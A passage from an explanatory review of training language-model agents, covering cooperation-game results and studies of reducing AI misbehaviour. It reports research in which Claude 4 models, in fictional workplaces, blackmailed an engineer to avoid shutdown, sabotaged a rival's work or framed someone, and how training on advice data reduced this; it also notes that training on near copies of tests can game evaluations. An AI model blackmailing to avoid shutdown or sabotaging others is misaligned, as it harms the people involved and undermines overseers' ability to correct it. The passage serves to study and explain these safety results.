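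This main test changed the stories and private facts but kept the families and the partner, an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B. To change the partner, Kang and colleagues had the trained agent play with a copy of itself. Its success rate stayed at 28.3%, but its lead over PPO fell from 3.3 points to 1.1. They also tested the agent in SOTOPIA without further training, and it received higher ratings than the untrained model and the PPO version with both kinds of partner. SOTOPIA is not a fully independent test, because Kang and colleagues adapted their own scenarios from its situations.

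Ratings are also a weaker measure. Of the conversations across thirteen models that a language model rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the character's goal, 36% failed the checks. The underlying model matters too. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.8% of conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 82.5% without any of this training. Rerunning the Concordia contest with one of these models could produce very different scores.

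### Near copies and distant situations

The most detailed comparison of training on near copies of a test with training on something quite different is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which is about misbehaviour in general rather than cooperation games. The paper describes how Anthropic dealt with Claude 4 models that, in fictional workplaces, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's work or framed somebody for a crime.

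The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented situations that closely resembled the test, with answers in which the AI declined to misbehave. The team then tried answers in which the AI also explained its values. The third dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In these conversations, the AI has no goal of its own to protect and only replies. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in the three kinds of test. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

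| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies, the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, the AI declines and explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result from near copies with about a twenty-eighth as much text. More importantly, the model trained on it did best in a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near copies lowered the misbehaviour rate in the test but not in the broader check. An example from actual use is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker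 than the controlled one because the two models also differ in other ways.

Training on near copies of the test scenarios also makes the test unreliable for detecting problems. If the rate falls from 22% to 1%, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved more broadly or has only learned to handle that kind of scene. Contest organisers hold some scenarios back for the same reason, because teams can tune their agents to the public ones.

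The quality of the advice mattered more than its topic. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

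Applying these results to cooperation takes some care, because declining to blackmail is a rule that holds in every situation, while an agent in a mixed-motive game has to cooperate with some partners and stop cooperating with others. The closest parallel among the cooperation studies is Liu and colleagues' Mistral model. Its training in one game carried over to another, but it never faced an exploiter.

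Models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on separate documents describing different values, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has the same ambiguity, since "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" fit the training equally well. To find out which rule an agent has learned, a tester needs a held-out situation in which the candidate rules require different actions.
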